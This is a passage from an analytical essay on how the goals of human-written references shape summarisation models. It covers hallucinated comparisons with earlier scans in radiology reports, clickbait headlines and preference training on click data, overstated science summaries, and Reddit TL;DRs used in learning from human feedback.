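| XSum | 374 and 21 | 55% | 0% | 45% |

The XSum figure is 22 percentage points below the one from Maynez and colleagues. Chance can't explain this gap, since with samples of 200 and 500 the estimates would typically be off by only about 4 and 2 points. The two groups probably counted different things. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark individual words, and a single unsupported word was enough for a reference to be counted. Tejaswin and colleagues labelled whole summaries, looking for a missing name, event or idea, and had a separate category for references that require some reasoning. Maynez and colleagues give as an example of misused material a reference that says "President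 Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two. Tejaswin and colleagues' scheme could allow this as a sound inference.

People disagree about what counts as support, so neither figure is the true rate. Even with written definitions, the two annotators in the second audit initially agreed on only 68% to 73% of the examples and settled the rest by discussing them with the third author. But both audits found that most of XSum's references contain something a model could not get from the article.

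The faults in Gigaword are more mixed. One headline, "London testing, please ignore", is attached to a report of a rugby match, which is simply a mistake. Another refers to an "Israel-Hezbollah ceasefire" where the passage mentions only "Lebanese guerrillas", and so relies on context that a newspaper reader could be expected to know. The same headline also ends with the reporter's byline.

CNN/Daily Mail comes out as the cleanest of the three partly because none of the audit's six labels covers omission. A highlight that leaves out the main event counts as sound if everything in it is in the article, so the audit would have missed the fault that Stiennon and colleagues found in 13 of their 20 cases.

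### Scans that the model never sees

Radiologists often compare a new scan with earlier ones, since the doctor who ordered it may want to know whether pneumonia is clearing or fluid is building up. Their reports are full of phrases like "unchanged from the prior radiograph". Developers have usually trained report-writing models on single current scans paired with their reports, so the models learn to write comparisons with earlier scans they were not given.

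Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched about 227,000 reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset of chest X-rays, for 18 words that can signal a comparison. They found at least one of these words in 76.3% of the reports. This somewhat overstates how many reports make comparisons, because the most common word, "change", also appears in descriptions such as "degenerative changes in the spine". But "unchanged" alone appeared in 28.5% of reports, and "prior" in 24.8%.

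A phrase like "heart size is stable" compares a scan with an earlier one but doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is a normal size. A doctor with the earlier report can look that up. When a model writes the same words about a patient's first X-ray, the comparison is false, and the reader still can't tell whether the heart is a normal size.

Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, tested whether such phrases come from the training reports. Their model, RadTex, takes a chest X-ray and predicts the words of the report. When they trained it on the original MIMIC-CXR reports, 43.0% of the reports it generated referred to earlier scans that it had not been given. They then deleted every sentence in the training reports that their pattern-matching program flagged as a reference to an earlier scan, and trained the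 model again. References to earlier scans in the generated reports fell by 99.8%, which would leave them in roughly one report in a thousand.

Quigley and colleagues also used a program that lists the conditions a report mentions, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. They scored clinical accuracy by checking the list for each generated report against the list for the radiologist's report, and deleting the comparisons lowered this score by 4.0%. This makes sense, because a sentence saying that fluid has increased also says that there is fluid, and deleting it removes both facts. But without the comparisons, the part of the network that processes images got slightly better at classifying diseases. Its score for ranking affected scans above unaffected ones rose from 78.7 to 79.3 out of 100.

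### Why deletion is stronger evidence than an audit

An audit can show that references and outputs have the same fault, but the two could have different causes. A model might write "again seen" because the phrase appeared in other medical text it was trained on. Or it might correctly infer from surgical wires in a patient's chest that there were earlier scans. Maynez and colleagues had this problem with XSum, where some of the unsupported content came from the models' own misreadings.

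Quigley and colleagues deleted the sentences they suspected of causing the references and kept the rest of the training the same. The scans still showed surgical wires, and the model had the same design. Almost all the references disappeared, so the deleted sentences must have been their main source. If the references had come mainly from the images or the network's structure, most of them should have remained.

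The 99.8% needs some care, however, because the researchers used the same program to delete sentences and to count references afterwards. They describe the deleted sentences as those containing "prior" or "compar", which left other comparisons in the text. They trained their final model on this filtered text, and the sample reports they print from it include statements that swelling "is again seen" and that it "has worsened". So the model stopped using the phrases that the researchers had removed but still used some that they had left in. This is further evidence that the comparisons came from the training text, but it also means that the model still made comparisons with scans it had not been given.

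The experiment also can't separate the effect of the radiologists' purpose from that of their wording, since deleting a sentence removes both. It had no control in which the researchers deleted the same number of unrelated sentences. Such a control would hardly change the finding about references to earlier scans, but it would help show whether the 4.0% loss came from losing comparisons or just from having less text.

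A weaker comparison supports the same conclusion. *RA-RRG* (2025) describes a system that builds its reports from key phrases extracted from existing ones. The word "prior" appeared in 0.98% of its reports, against 7.70% and 24.31% for two systems trained on sentences that refer to earlier studies. The systems also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the training sentences alone.

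### Rewriting the reports

Deleting a whole sentence also removes any other information in it, so Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove only the comparisons. They edited 103 reports by hand and used them to develop two automatic methods. One picked out sentences with comparisons and had GPT-3 rewrite them. The other, a smaller model called GILBERT, marked each word as one to keep or remove. GILBERT matched the hand-edited versions better, with a score of 0.84 against 0.56, and was cheaper. Processing the whole dataset with GPT-3 would have cost an estimated $16,560, or $92,000 without the first step of picking out sentences.

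GILBERT cut the number of comparison words in MIMIC-CXR from 259,376 to 82,074. Ramesh and colleagues retrained a report-writing system on the cleaned reports and tested it against reports that a radiologist and two medical students had cleaned by hand. Its scores improved slightly on all three measures. The score for matching medical terms and the relations between them rose from 0.108 to 0.111 in the best-scoring setup. All three measure general agreement, so they don't isolate references to earlier scans. The system also reuses existing reports or sentences that it retrieves, so cleaning its source text removes comparisons from its output more or less automatically. Cleaning is therefore a useful remedy, but this experiment is a weaker test of what a model learns than the RadTex experiment.

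Some phrases can't be corrected from the text alone. For the hand-cleaned test reports, Ramesh and colleagues told their medical annotators to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state, such as "heart size is abnormal". A program given only the sentence has no way to determine which description is right. GILBERT can only delete text, and it sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours".

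### Training against the comparisons

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, kept the original training and tried to correct the model afterwards. They took about 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports containing the string "compar" and had GPT-4 edit out the references to earlier exams. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". They paired each original with its edited version and marked the edited version as preferred.

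Direct preference optimisation trains the report-writing model on such pairs without a separate preference model. It uses the same loss as a preference model, but the score of a text $y$ for an input $x$ is

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model now gives the text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Lowering the loss makes the edited report more likely relative to the original. Most lines in the two reports are identical, so the researchers also tried giving these lines a lower weight, $\gamma$. All lines count equally when $\gamma = 1$, and only the changed lines count when $\gamma = 0$.

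They tested each version on 1,383 studies, using a list of 43 word fragments to detect references to earlier exams. A radiologist or trainee radiologist also checked the reports for 33 studies, without knowing which model had written them, and recorded errors serious enough to affect the patient's care.

| Further training | Lines citing an earlier exam, per report | Reports citing one | Reports with a serious error |
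|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Imitating the edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| Preferences, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| Preferences, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| Preferences, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

Preference training cut the references by two thirds or more. The version that cut them most also made serious errors most often, although with 33 studies the difference between 64% and 85% is only seven reports. Giving all lines equal weight looks like the better choice because it didn't increase serious errors, though a little over a quarter of reports still cited an exam that the model hadn't seen.

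Imitating the edited reports barely helped, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't remove the habit, which seems to contradict the RadTex result. Judging by their own counts, though, imitation may have helped so little because many references remained in the edited reports. GPT-4 caught only about 60% of them, and the 19,806 edited training reports still had 23,169 lines that appeared to cite an earlier exam, or 1.17 per report. The model that imitated them produced 1.28 per report, about what one would expect from a model that learns to match its targets. The prompts may also have contributed, because they included the section of the original report that names the exams used for comparison, where there was one. A prompt could therefore mention an earlier exam that the model wasn't shown.

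*Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) describes a newer approach that requires no retraining. It adjusts a model's internal state as the model writes, to steer it away from comparisons.

### Giving the model the missing context

All these remedies teach a model not to compare, but doctors often need the comparison in a radiology report. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, instead gave models much of what the radiologist had: scans from several angles, the reason for the examination, the technique used, and earlier scans with their reports where these existed. In the mixture formula, this moves part of the assumed context $c$ to the left-hand side, so the model learns $p(y \mid x, c)$ and no longer has to average over histories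 it isn't given.

Adding context, including earlier scans, improved the reports of all three models tested, most of all the largest. Reports have a findings section, which describes the scan, and an impression section, which interprets it. On a measure of how well a generated report's medical content matches the original, the 7-billion-parameter Lingshu rose from 38.7 to 43.6 for findings and from 49.3 to 57.0 for impressions. Earlier scans accounted for only part of the benefit. In tests of MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter model, adding them after the other kinds of context raised the score by 0.3 points for findings and 1.2 for impressions, out of total gains of 2.8 and 5.5.

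In a more revealing test, Kang, Lee and colleagues trained one copy of MedGemma with context and one without, then had both write reports without context. They searched the reports for 33 words and phrases that suggest a comparison, such as "unchanged" and "new". The copy trained without context used them in 22.9% of its findings and 43.8% of its impressions, compared with 10.7% and 25.8% for the copy trained with context. A model trained on single scans can't learn the connection between comparisons and the scans they refer to. The copy trained with context had seen both together, and apparently learned to make fewer comparisons when there was nothing to compare.

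Many comparisons remained, however. Some may be false alarms, since words like "increased" can describe a single image. Others may come from gaps in the supplied history, because the models received at most the two most recent earlier studies, and a radiologist may have looked further back or at scans from another hospital. The advantage in quality also mostly disappeared without the context. The copy trained with context scored 40.6 on findings, against 40.2 for the other, and did slightly worse on impressions. A hospital that wants the better reports therefore has to supply the history each time.

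*TALON* (2026) extends the approach with a model that accepts any number of earlier scans, from none up to a limit, and the time since each one. But a longer history also gives a model more irrelevant material that can mislead it. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), researchers tested this risk by placing up to five invented reports before the current case, on subjects such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. They made all the invented reports normal if the current chest X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal if it was normal.

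Models still make unsupported comparisons. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), three chest radiologists rated emergency-department reports from five models without knowing the source, and the published examples include comparison statements by Lingshu and by MAIRA-2, a model designed to accept earlier studies. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that two physicians found fewer unsupported comparisons in a new system's output than in its base model's. They still found some, and reports from both systems often contained errors of some kind.

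## Headlines and other text written to attract readers

Headline writers sometimes leave out a fact because readers don't know it and will have to click to find out. *Saved You A Click* (2022) describes a model that looks for the missing facts in the articles. One of its headlines promises "the Perfect Thing to Say When Someone Is Rude". Another warns about an "innocent activity" that helps spread a virus indoors, which turns out to be singing without a mask. A model that learned to summarise from such headlines would learn to mention the main fact without stating it. A radiologist who writes "unchanged" leaves out information because the reader is expected to have the earlier report. Supplying more context improved the radiology reports, but it wouldn't help with these headlines because the missing fact is already in the article.

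Headlines also have to fit a small space, and online editors choose words that people are likely to search for. But *Clickbait?* (2019) argues that researchers who treat headline writing as summarisation overlook its main purpose, getting people to read the article. In one of its examples, "$2 Billion Worth of Free Media for Trump" drew almost three times as many readers as "Measuring Trump's Media Dominance".

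A model trained on headlines might therefore withhold information, exaggerate, or make claims that the article doesn't support. These faults can occur separately. The headline about rudeness makes no false claim, but people who don't click learn nothing from it. In an experiment on competition for attention, Serra-Garcia found that incentives to attract readers can reduce what readers know, and that missing information can lead to false beliefs. Exaggeration is harder to count. Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) say in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* that news highlights and introductions sometimes exaggerate to win clicks, and that models trained on them learn "pitch generation". They scored factual consistency but did not measure exaggeration separately.

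### Do articles support their headlines?

Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, asked three people to judge whether headlines followed from their articles. They took 1,000 examples from Gigaword and 1,000 from JAMUL, a collection of Japanese newspaper articles with their print headlines. A headline passed if at least two judges agreed that the text supported it.

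| Dataset | Supported by the opening | Supported by the full article |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 70.3% (first sentence) | 92.8% |
| JAMUL | 61.4% (first three sentences) | 94.2% |

Developers had usually trained headline models on the openings alone. When compared with those openings, 30% of the Gigaword headlines and 39% of the Japanese ones fail, but only 7% and 6% fail when compared with the full articles. Most of the mismatch therefore came from cutting the articles short, and very little from the headline writers' aims. The cutting probably also explains many of the faults that Tejaswin and colleagues counted in Gigaword, since they too compared its headlines with short passages. But both collections come from newspapers and news agencies, and headlines from a site that depends on clicks could fail much more often.

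To test whether training on unsupported headlines made models less truthful, Matsumaru and colleagues trained classifiers to detect such headlines. They removed 29% of the Gigaword training pairs and 51% of the Japanese ones, then paired the same articles with model-written headlines instead. One person checked 109 headlines from each model. The truthful share rose from 77% to 85% on Gigaword (nine more headlines) and from 90% to 93% on the Japanese dataset JAMUL (three more). On a much larger sample, the Gigaword classifier rated 86% of headlines truthful before the change and 94% after, but the same classifier had also selected the training data.

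Even without this cleaning, the models' headlines were more truthful than the ones they learned from. About 10% of the Japanese outputs failed, against 39% of the human headlines, although different people judged the two sets. One likely reason is that unsupported details vary from story to story, so no single detail is probable enough for a model to write it. The unsupported details that models did add were often formulaic. One model added "dollar lower against yen" to its headline for a report that Tokyo stocks had risen, and another ended a headline about blood clots with an unfounded credit to the *Detroit News*.

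Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Why is this misleading?*, audited machine-written headlines on a larger scale to train ExHalder, a system that detects unsupported ones. Raters with journalism degrees checked 6,270 headlines from the model NHNet and marked 1,934 of them, or 31%, as unsupported. That figure may overstate how often readers would see such errors, since Shen and colleagues describe them as infrequent. The audit included no human-written headlines for comparison, so it can't show whether NHNet learned this fault from its training text.

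In one of their examples, NHNet turned a teasing title into a false claim. An article about the British soap opera *Hollyoaks* was titled "Does Kyle die in Hollyoaks?" The raters rejected NHNet's headline, "Kyle takes his own life in Hollyoaks".

### Training on clicks

Publishers can also find out which headlines attract readers by running A/B tests, in which they show different versions to different visitors and count the clicks. Upworthy, an American website, tested 150,817 versions of its headlines and images between January 2013 and April 2015. As *LOLA* (2024) explains, visitors saw the headline, and sometimes an image, before they could see the article. They chose whether to click without knowing if the headline was accurate, so its accuracy couldn't affect their choice.

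Developers can train a model on these tests by marking the headline with the higher click rate as preferred. But single tests are noisy. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) gives the example of an article about the death penalty. A headline about the $3 million cost of an execution got 19 clicks from 3,017 views. Another cited the execution of innocent people as reason enough to end the death penalty, then trailed off with "But This?", and got 26 clicks from 2,974 views. Sudhir attributes the 38% higher click rate to framing, but more than a quarter of the time, two equally attractive headlines would differ by at least this much by chance.

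Nieman Lab reports that Claire Robertson and colleagues studied about 105,000 Upworthy headlines from thousands of tests. They found that each extra negative word, such as "ugly" or "troubling", raised the click rate by 2.3%, for example from 1.50% to about 1.53%.

Preference training can make a model overuse features that give headlines only a modest advantage. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, tried to prevent this by giving models tested explanations for why headlines succeed. A later version of their work, *From What Works to Why It Works*, reports that standard training on A/B tests, without the explanations, raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The model also used more hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary. In Sudhir's account of the same work, clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common.

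The standard training used direct preference optimisation, the method that Banerjee and colleagues used on radiology reports, and a simplified case shows how it can have such a large effect. Suppose headlines with a certain word win a share $w$ of their comparisons against headlines without it, and no other feature matters. Let $m$ be the share of the model's headlines that contain the word before training, and $m'$ the share afterwards. The loss is lowest when

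$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A common value for the constant $\beta$ is 0.1, which raises the odds of winning to the tenth power. A word that wins 60% of its comparisons would go from appearing in 0.7% of headlines to 29%. Imitation training on the winning headlines alone would have a much smaller effect. If the word appeared in 0.7% of all tested headlines, it would appear in 0.84% of the winners, and the model would learn to match that rate.

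A model asked to make a text more engaging may distort it even without special training. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite *New York Times* articles to be more engaging, and the rewrites were also more politically polarising on average. Among the 13,508 original articles, the more engaging ones also tended to be more polarising, even within the same topics, so the model may have learned this association from human writing. But GPT-4o-mini also scored the articles for both qualities, so its own associations could have influenced the result. The researchers did check its scores against human ratings of about 1,000 articles.

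### Training on a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025) used a language model as the audience in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters with different biographies, chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the versions that most characters preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the characters' comments.

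The models became more persuasive after training with text feedback. The trained Qwen's social-media posts beat those of the original Qwen 57.5% of the time, and the trained Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of their comparisons. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 cases. In each setting, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for several faults. The table gives the share of messages with each fault before and after training with text feedback.

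| Setting and fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

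Most of the faults became more common, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. The clearest case is disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts, which rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49. One of these posts reported 80 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, when the article gave the number as at least 78. But Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training. Some of the other large percentage increases come from very few messages. For example, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 39.6%, which is about four more pitches.

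The paper's abstract also combines results from different training runs, pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain came from plain imitation of the winners, which increased deception by only 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise came from text feedback. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by traits such as age and income, the trained models again won more often. Populism and misrepresentation rose too, but on average disinformation in the election messages did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

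The winning messages in this experiment had no human authors, so the added faults did not come from imitating new human text. Having an audience choose between messages was enough to produce many of these faults. Like Upworthy's visitors, the characters saw the messages without the facts behind them, so they had little chance to penalise invented claims. El and Zou suggest that real users might do better because they can draw on outside knowledge.

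### The part of the purpose worth keeping

A publisher who asks a model for a headline wants people to read the article, so part of the headline writer's purpose is also part of the intended task. The popular headline about Trump gave readers a specific figure that the duller version lacked. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as the overuse of otherwise legitimate techniques for engaging readers. Its system uses one model to strengthen the techniques an editor wants and another to limit their overuse.

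Two training experiments suggest that developers can reduce the distortion while keeping much of the appeal. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, human evaluators preferred headlines from the model trained with explanations 38% of the time, and those from standard training 31.5%. The explanations also reduced clickbait and hyperbole, even though the model was not instructed to avoid them. Cheng and colleagues trained a model for both engagement and a controlled level of polarisation. Its articles were more engaging than the originals and not significantly more polarising, though putting more weight on reducing polarisation generally made them somewhat less engaging.

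None of this makes headlines better targets for a summariser. People often ask for a summary so that they don't have to read the article, and a headline written to make them read it doesn't help with that.

### Overstated science

Scientists and universities also compete for attention, and their abstracts and press releases can oversell a finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether models make research sound more general than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from ten models released by March 2025. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, described the results in the present tense, or recommended an action.

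In one trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, at two particular doses. In its summary, Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The test also counts smaller changes, such as writing that surgery "is associated" with less cancer when the abstract said "was associated". The table shows the share of texts with at least one broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts.

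| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

A summary can preserve the scope of a conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise medical research for other experts. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how broad their conclusions were, while the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones.

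Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models could absorb this habit from their training text, much as they absorb gender and racial biases. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones. A model that averages over both kinds of author could use the broader style in a medical summary. The researchers did not examine press releases, though they note that university media offices may have stronger reasons to hype research than *Journal Watch* contributors do. A broad conclusion isn't necessarily promotional, since the evidence sometimes justifies one.

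Later training may matter more for the differences between models. Developers use much of the same public text, yet the rates in the table range from 31% to 89% for the same simple request. Llama 2 had a rate of 51%, well below its successor's 89%, although successive versions can also differ in their pretraining text. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that human raters favour confident, widely applicable answers, so training on their ratings teaches models to drop qualifications. They cite the 41% rate of ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, but this is weak evidence because companies usually train preview models on human ratings too.

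The effect of asking models to avoid inaccuracies is hard to explain either way. If models infer an author from the prompt, as Andreas argues, the request should have made them write more like careful scientists. It reduced broad conclusions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but increased them for the other three models in the table. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy causes it, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this.

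The experiment can't identify the cause because the researchers only had access to finished models. Developers could have a model summarise the same abstracts before and after its training on human ratings. They could also train two copies from scratch, one without press releases and promotional abstracts, and compare the results.

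## Summaries that authors write of their own text

Scientists who write abstracts and Reddit users who end long posts with a TL;DR are summarising their own text. These authors know their material better than a hired summariser would. They also want something from the summary's readers, and they can include facts they know that aren't in the full text.

### The TL;DR on Reddit

"TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read", a reader's complaint. An author who adds it to their own post is apologising for its length and offering a short version to people who would otherwise scroll past. Many authors also use the TL;DR to ask those people for replies. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, a user forgot to give a boss the schedule from another job, and the TL;DR ends by asking how to apologise. Another user, whose landlord hasn't repaired a broken fridge for a month, adds "I JUST WANT A COLD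 BEER!" before asking what to do. A third describes a girlfriend who still talks to an ex, and finishes with "I'm confused" and a sad face.

Some forums require people to summarize their own posts. On r/tifu, where people confess to embarrassing mistakes, every post must end with a TL;DR that describes the mistake and its consequences. *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks* (2018) presents this rule as a reason to build a dataset from the forum, with the TL;DRs as long summaries and the titles as short ones. The rule brings the author's purpose closer to the intended task of summarization, though people who post there presumably also want to entertain.

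Authors sometimes summarise their situation rather than their post. An 18-year-old wrote to r/relationships about a girl who had offered her cheek when he tried to kiss her, and who didn't seem to think of them as a couple. In his TL;DR he wrote that their feelings were "obviously mutual" and that they had taken things slowly because of exams, but neither claim is in the post. The rating printed with the TL;DR is 7 out of 7 for coverage but 4 for accuracy. He may have been right on both points, but a model trained on this example learns to add details that it can't get from the post, as models did with the BBC's introductions.

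### Mining Reddit for summaries

In *TL;DR: Mining Reddit to Learn Automatic Summarization* (2017), Völske and colleagues used this custom to build a training dataset. They searched a large collection of Reddit posts and comments for "TL" followed by "DR", with up to three characters in between, and split each text there into a document and its summary. The version on Hugging Face has 3,848,330 pairs.

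Such a simple search makes mistakes. *Domain Specific Fine-tuning of Denoising Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Natural Language Summarization* (2022) reports many false matches from words like "abruptly" followed by a word that starts with "dr", such as "dropped". The original code also handled a TL;DR in the middle of a post badly, and could mistake most of the post for the summary. Better code fixes these errors, but it can't change what people were trying to do when they wrote their summaries. Webis (2019), the research group behind the dataset, acknowledged that the summaries were noisy and that it had "no tight control of summary types".

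Later datasets use the same method for more specialised purposes. *MentSum* (2022) collects posts from mental-health forums and treats the authors' TL;DRs as the correct summaries. People often write such posts to find support, and a summary written for that purpose may be a poor example of one meant to inform a clinician or a moderator.

### The letters as a prompt

In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI got summaries from GPT-2, which they had not trained specifically to summarise, by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of CNN and Daily Mail articles (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). They had the model generate 100 tokens, sampling from the two most likely options at each step, and kept the first three sentences as the summary.

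GPT-2's summaries scored an average of 21.4 across three versions of ROUGE. Without the "TL;DR" cue, the score fell to 15.0, so the cue clearly changed what GPT-2 wrote. But three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and the first three sentences scored 31.6. The summaries also confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. ROUGE may have understated their quality, because it compared them with highlights that journalists had written for readers of a news page, and a good TL;DR needn't resemble those highlights.

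GPT-2's training text came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, not from their posts, so it probably learned the meaning of "TL;DR" from blogs and other sites where people use it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes such varied text as containing "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". A TL;DR demonstrates summarising, along with anything else its author used it for.

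### Which Reddit summaries survived

Stiennon and colleagues trained directly on the Reddit data, after discarding most of it. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, all comments, posts longer than 512 tokens, posts on subjects such as suicide, and posts from forums that outsiders might not understand. They also removed posts whose titles began with "Edit" or "Update", because readers would need an earlier post to follow them. This left 287,790 posts.

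They then applied rules to the summaries and removed 57% of what remained. Some TL;DRs began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", so they probably weren't summaries. Others contained too much profanity or fell outside the range of 24 to 48 tokens. The researchers had noticed that summaries shorter than 16 tokens were usually poor. Their preference model later scored the rejected summaries more than 0.5 points lower on average. A 0.5-point gap corresponds to a prediction that people would choose the higher-scoring summary about 62% of the time. This is weak support for the rules, since the model also gave longer summaries higher scores, so the short ones would have scored lower anyway.

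The rules were about quality and length, but they probably also changed the mix of purposes. A minimum of 24 tokens removes one-line jokes, and a limit on profanity removes some of the angrier posts. Requests for advice could pass both tests easily. r/relationships supplied 54% of the final set of 123,169 posts, about 5% of which were held back for testing. Including smaller forums on dating and break-ups, about two thirds of the posts were about relationships. A model trained to summarise on this set learned mostly from people who hoped strangers would help with a personal problem.

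### Imitating summaries or comparing them

OpenAI had already trained models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labellers preferred the models' summaries to the human references, but the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the input. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers may have checked for it as a shortcut when judging summaries. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the labellers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The labellers' preference for the models' summaries was therefore weak evidence of which summaries were better by the researchers' own standard.

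Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely. Before seeing the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the original. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The team trained a preference model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to score highly with it.

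The table compares the results with those of models trained only to imitate the authors' TL;DRs. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Summary by | Preferred to the author's TL;DR | Given 7 out of 7 overall |
|---|---|---|
| Author | | 23% |
| Imitation model, 6.7 billion | | 20% |
| Imitation model, ten times the size of the smaller feedback model | 43% | |
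| Feedback model, 1.3 billion | 61% | |
| Feedback model, 6.7 billion | 70% | 45% |

A model that wrote as well as the authors would win about 50% of the time. The large imitation model came close to that, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one got the top score almost as often as the authors did, roughly as expected from successful imitation. To do much better, a model needed a standard other than the TL;DRs, and the comparisons provided one. The feedback models improved on every quality the labellers rated, most of all on coverage of the important points.

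Part of the advantage came from length. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback models learned to write up to the limit. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model of the labellers' choices that took account of who or what wrote each summary and of the two lengths. It can be written as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + b \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

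where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the estimated qualities of the two writers, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the summaries, and $b$ measures how much length matters. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero. With this correction, OpenAI reports, the larger feedback model's share of wins dropped from 70% to 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size. Most of the improvement therefore remains, assuming that extra words help every writer's summaries equally.

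The experiment can't show whether the problem was imitation or the TL;DRs. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers lacked the resources to put the same effort into collecting purpose-written summaries for a model to imitate. A model trained on those summaries might have closed much of the gap.

### The beach date

Stiennon and colleagues show how models with each kind of training summarized one post, about a young man going to the beach. He is 20 and has a date the next day with a girl he met at a festival. It is his first date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years.

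| In the post | Author's TL;DR | Imitation model | Feedback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is his first date ever | "First date after 3 years in a relationship" | Left out | Included |
| He met her a few days ago | Left out | Included | Left out |
| They are cycling to the beach | Mentions only the beach | Mentions only the beach | Included |
| He is nervous, excited and "a bit scared" | "terrified" | Left out | "a bit nervous and excited" |
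| He would like tips | Asks what to bring and do | Asks what to bring and do | Says he would like tips, and thanks the reader |

The author's version is the least faithful to his own post. One phrase would probably lead someone who read only the TL;DR to think he had just left a long relationship. "Terrified" is also stronger than anything in the post, and he may have used it to amuse people or win their sympathy. The imitation model's summary has neither the misleading phrase nor the exaggeration, which fits the earlier finding that models often miss details that vary from one author to the next. It ends as the author's does, with two questions that thousands of other posters could have asked, but it leaves out that this is his first date, the main reason he needs advice.

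Training on comparisons made the feedback model's summary more accurate, but the summary is still a request addressed to Reddit. It is written in the first person and includes a request for tips and a "Thanks!"

### Instructions to keep the purpose

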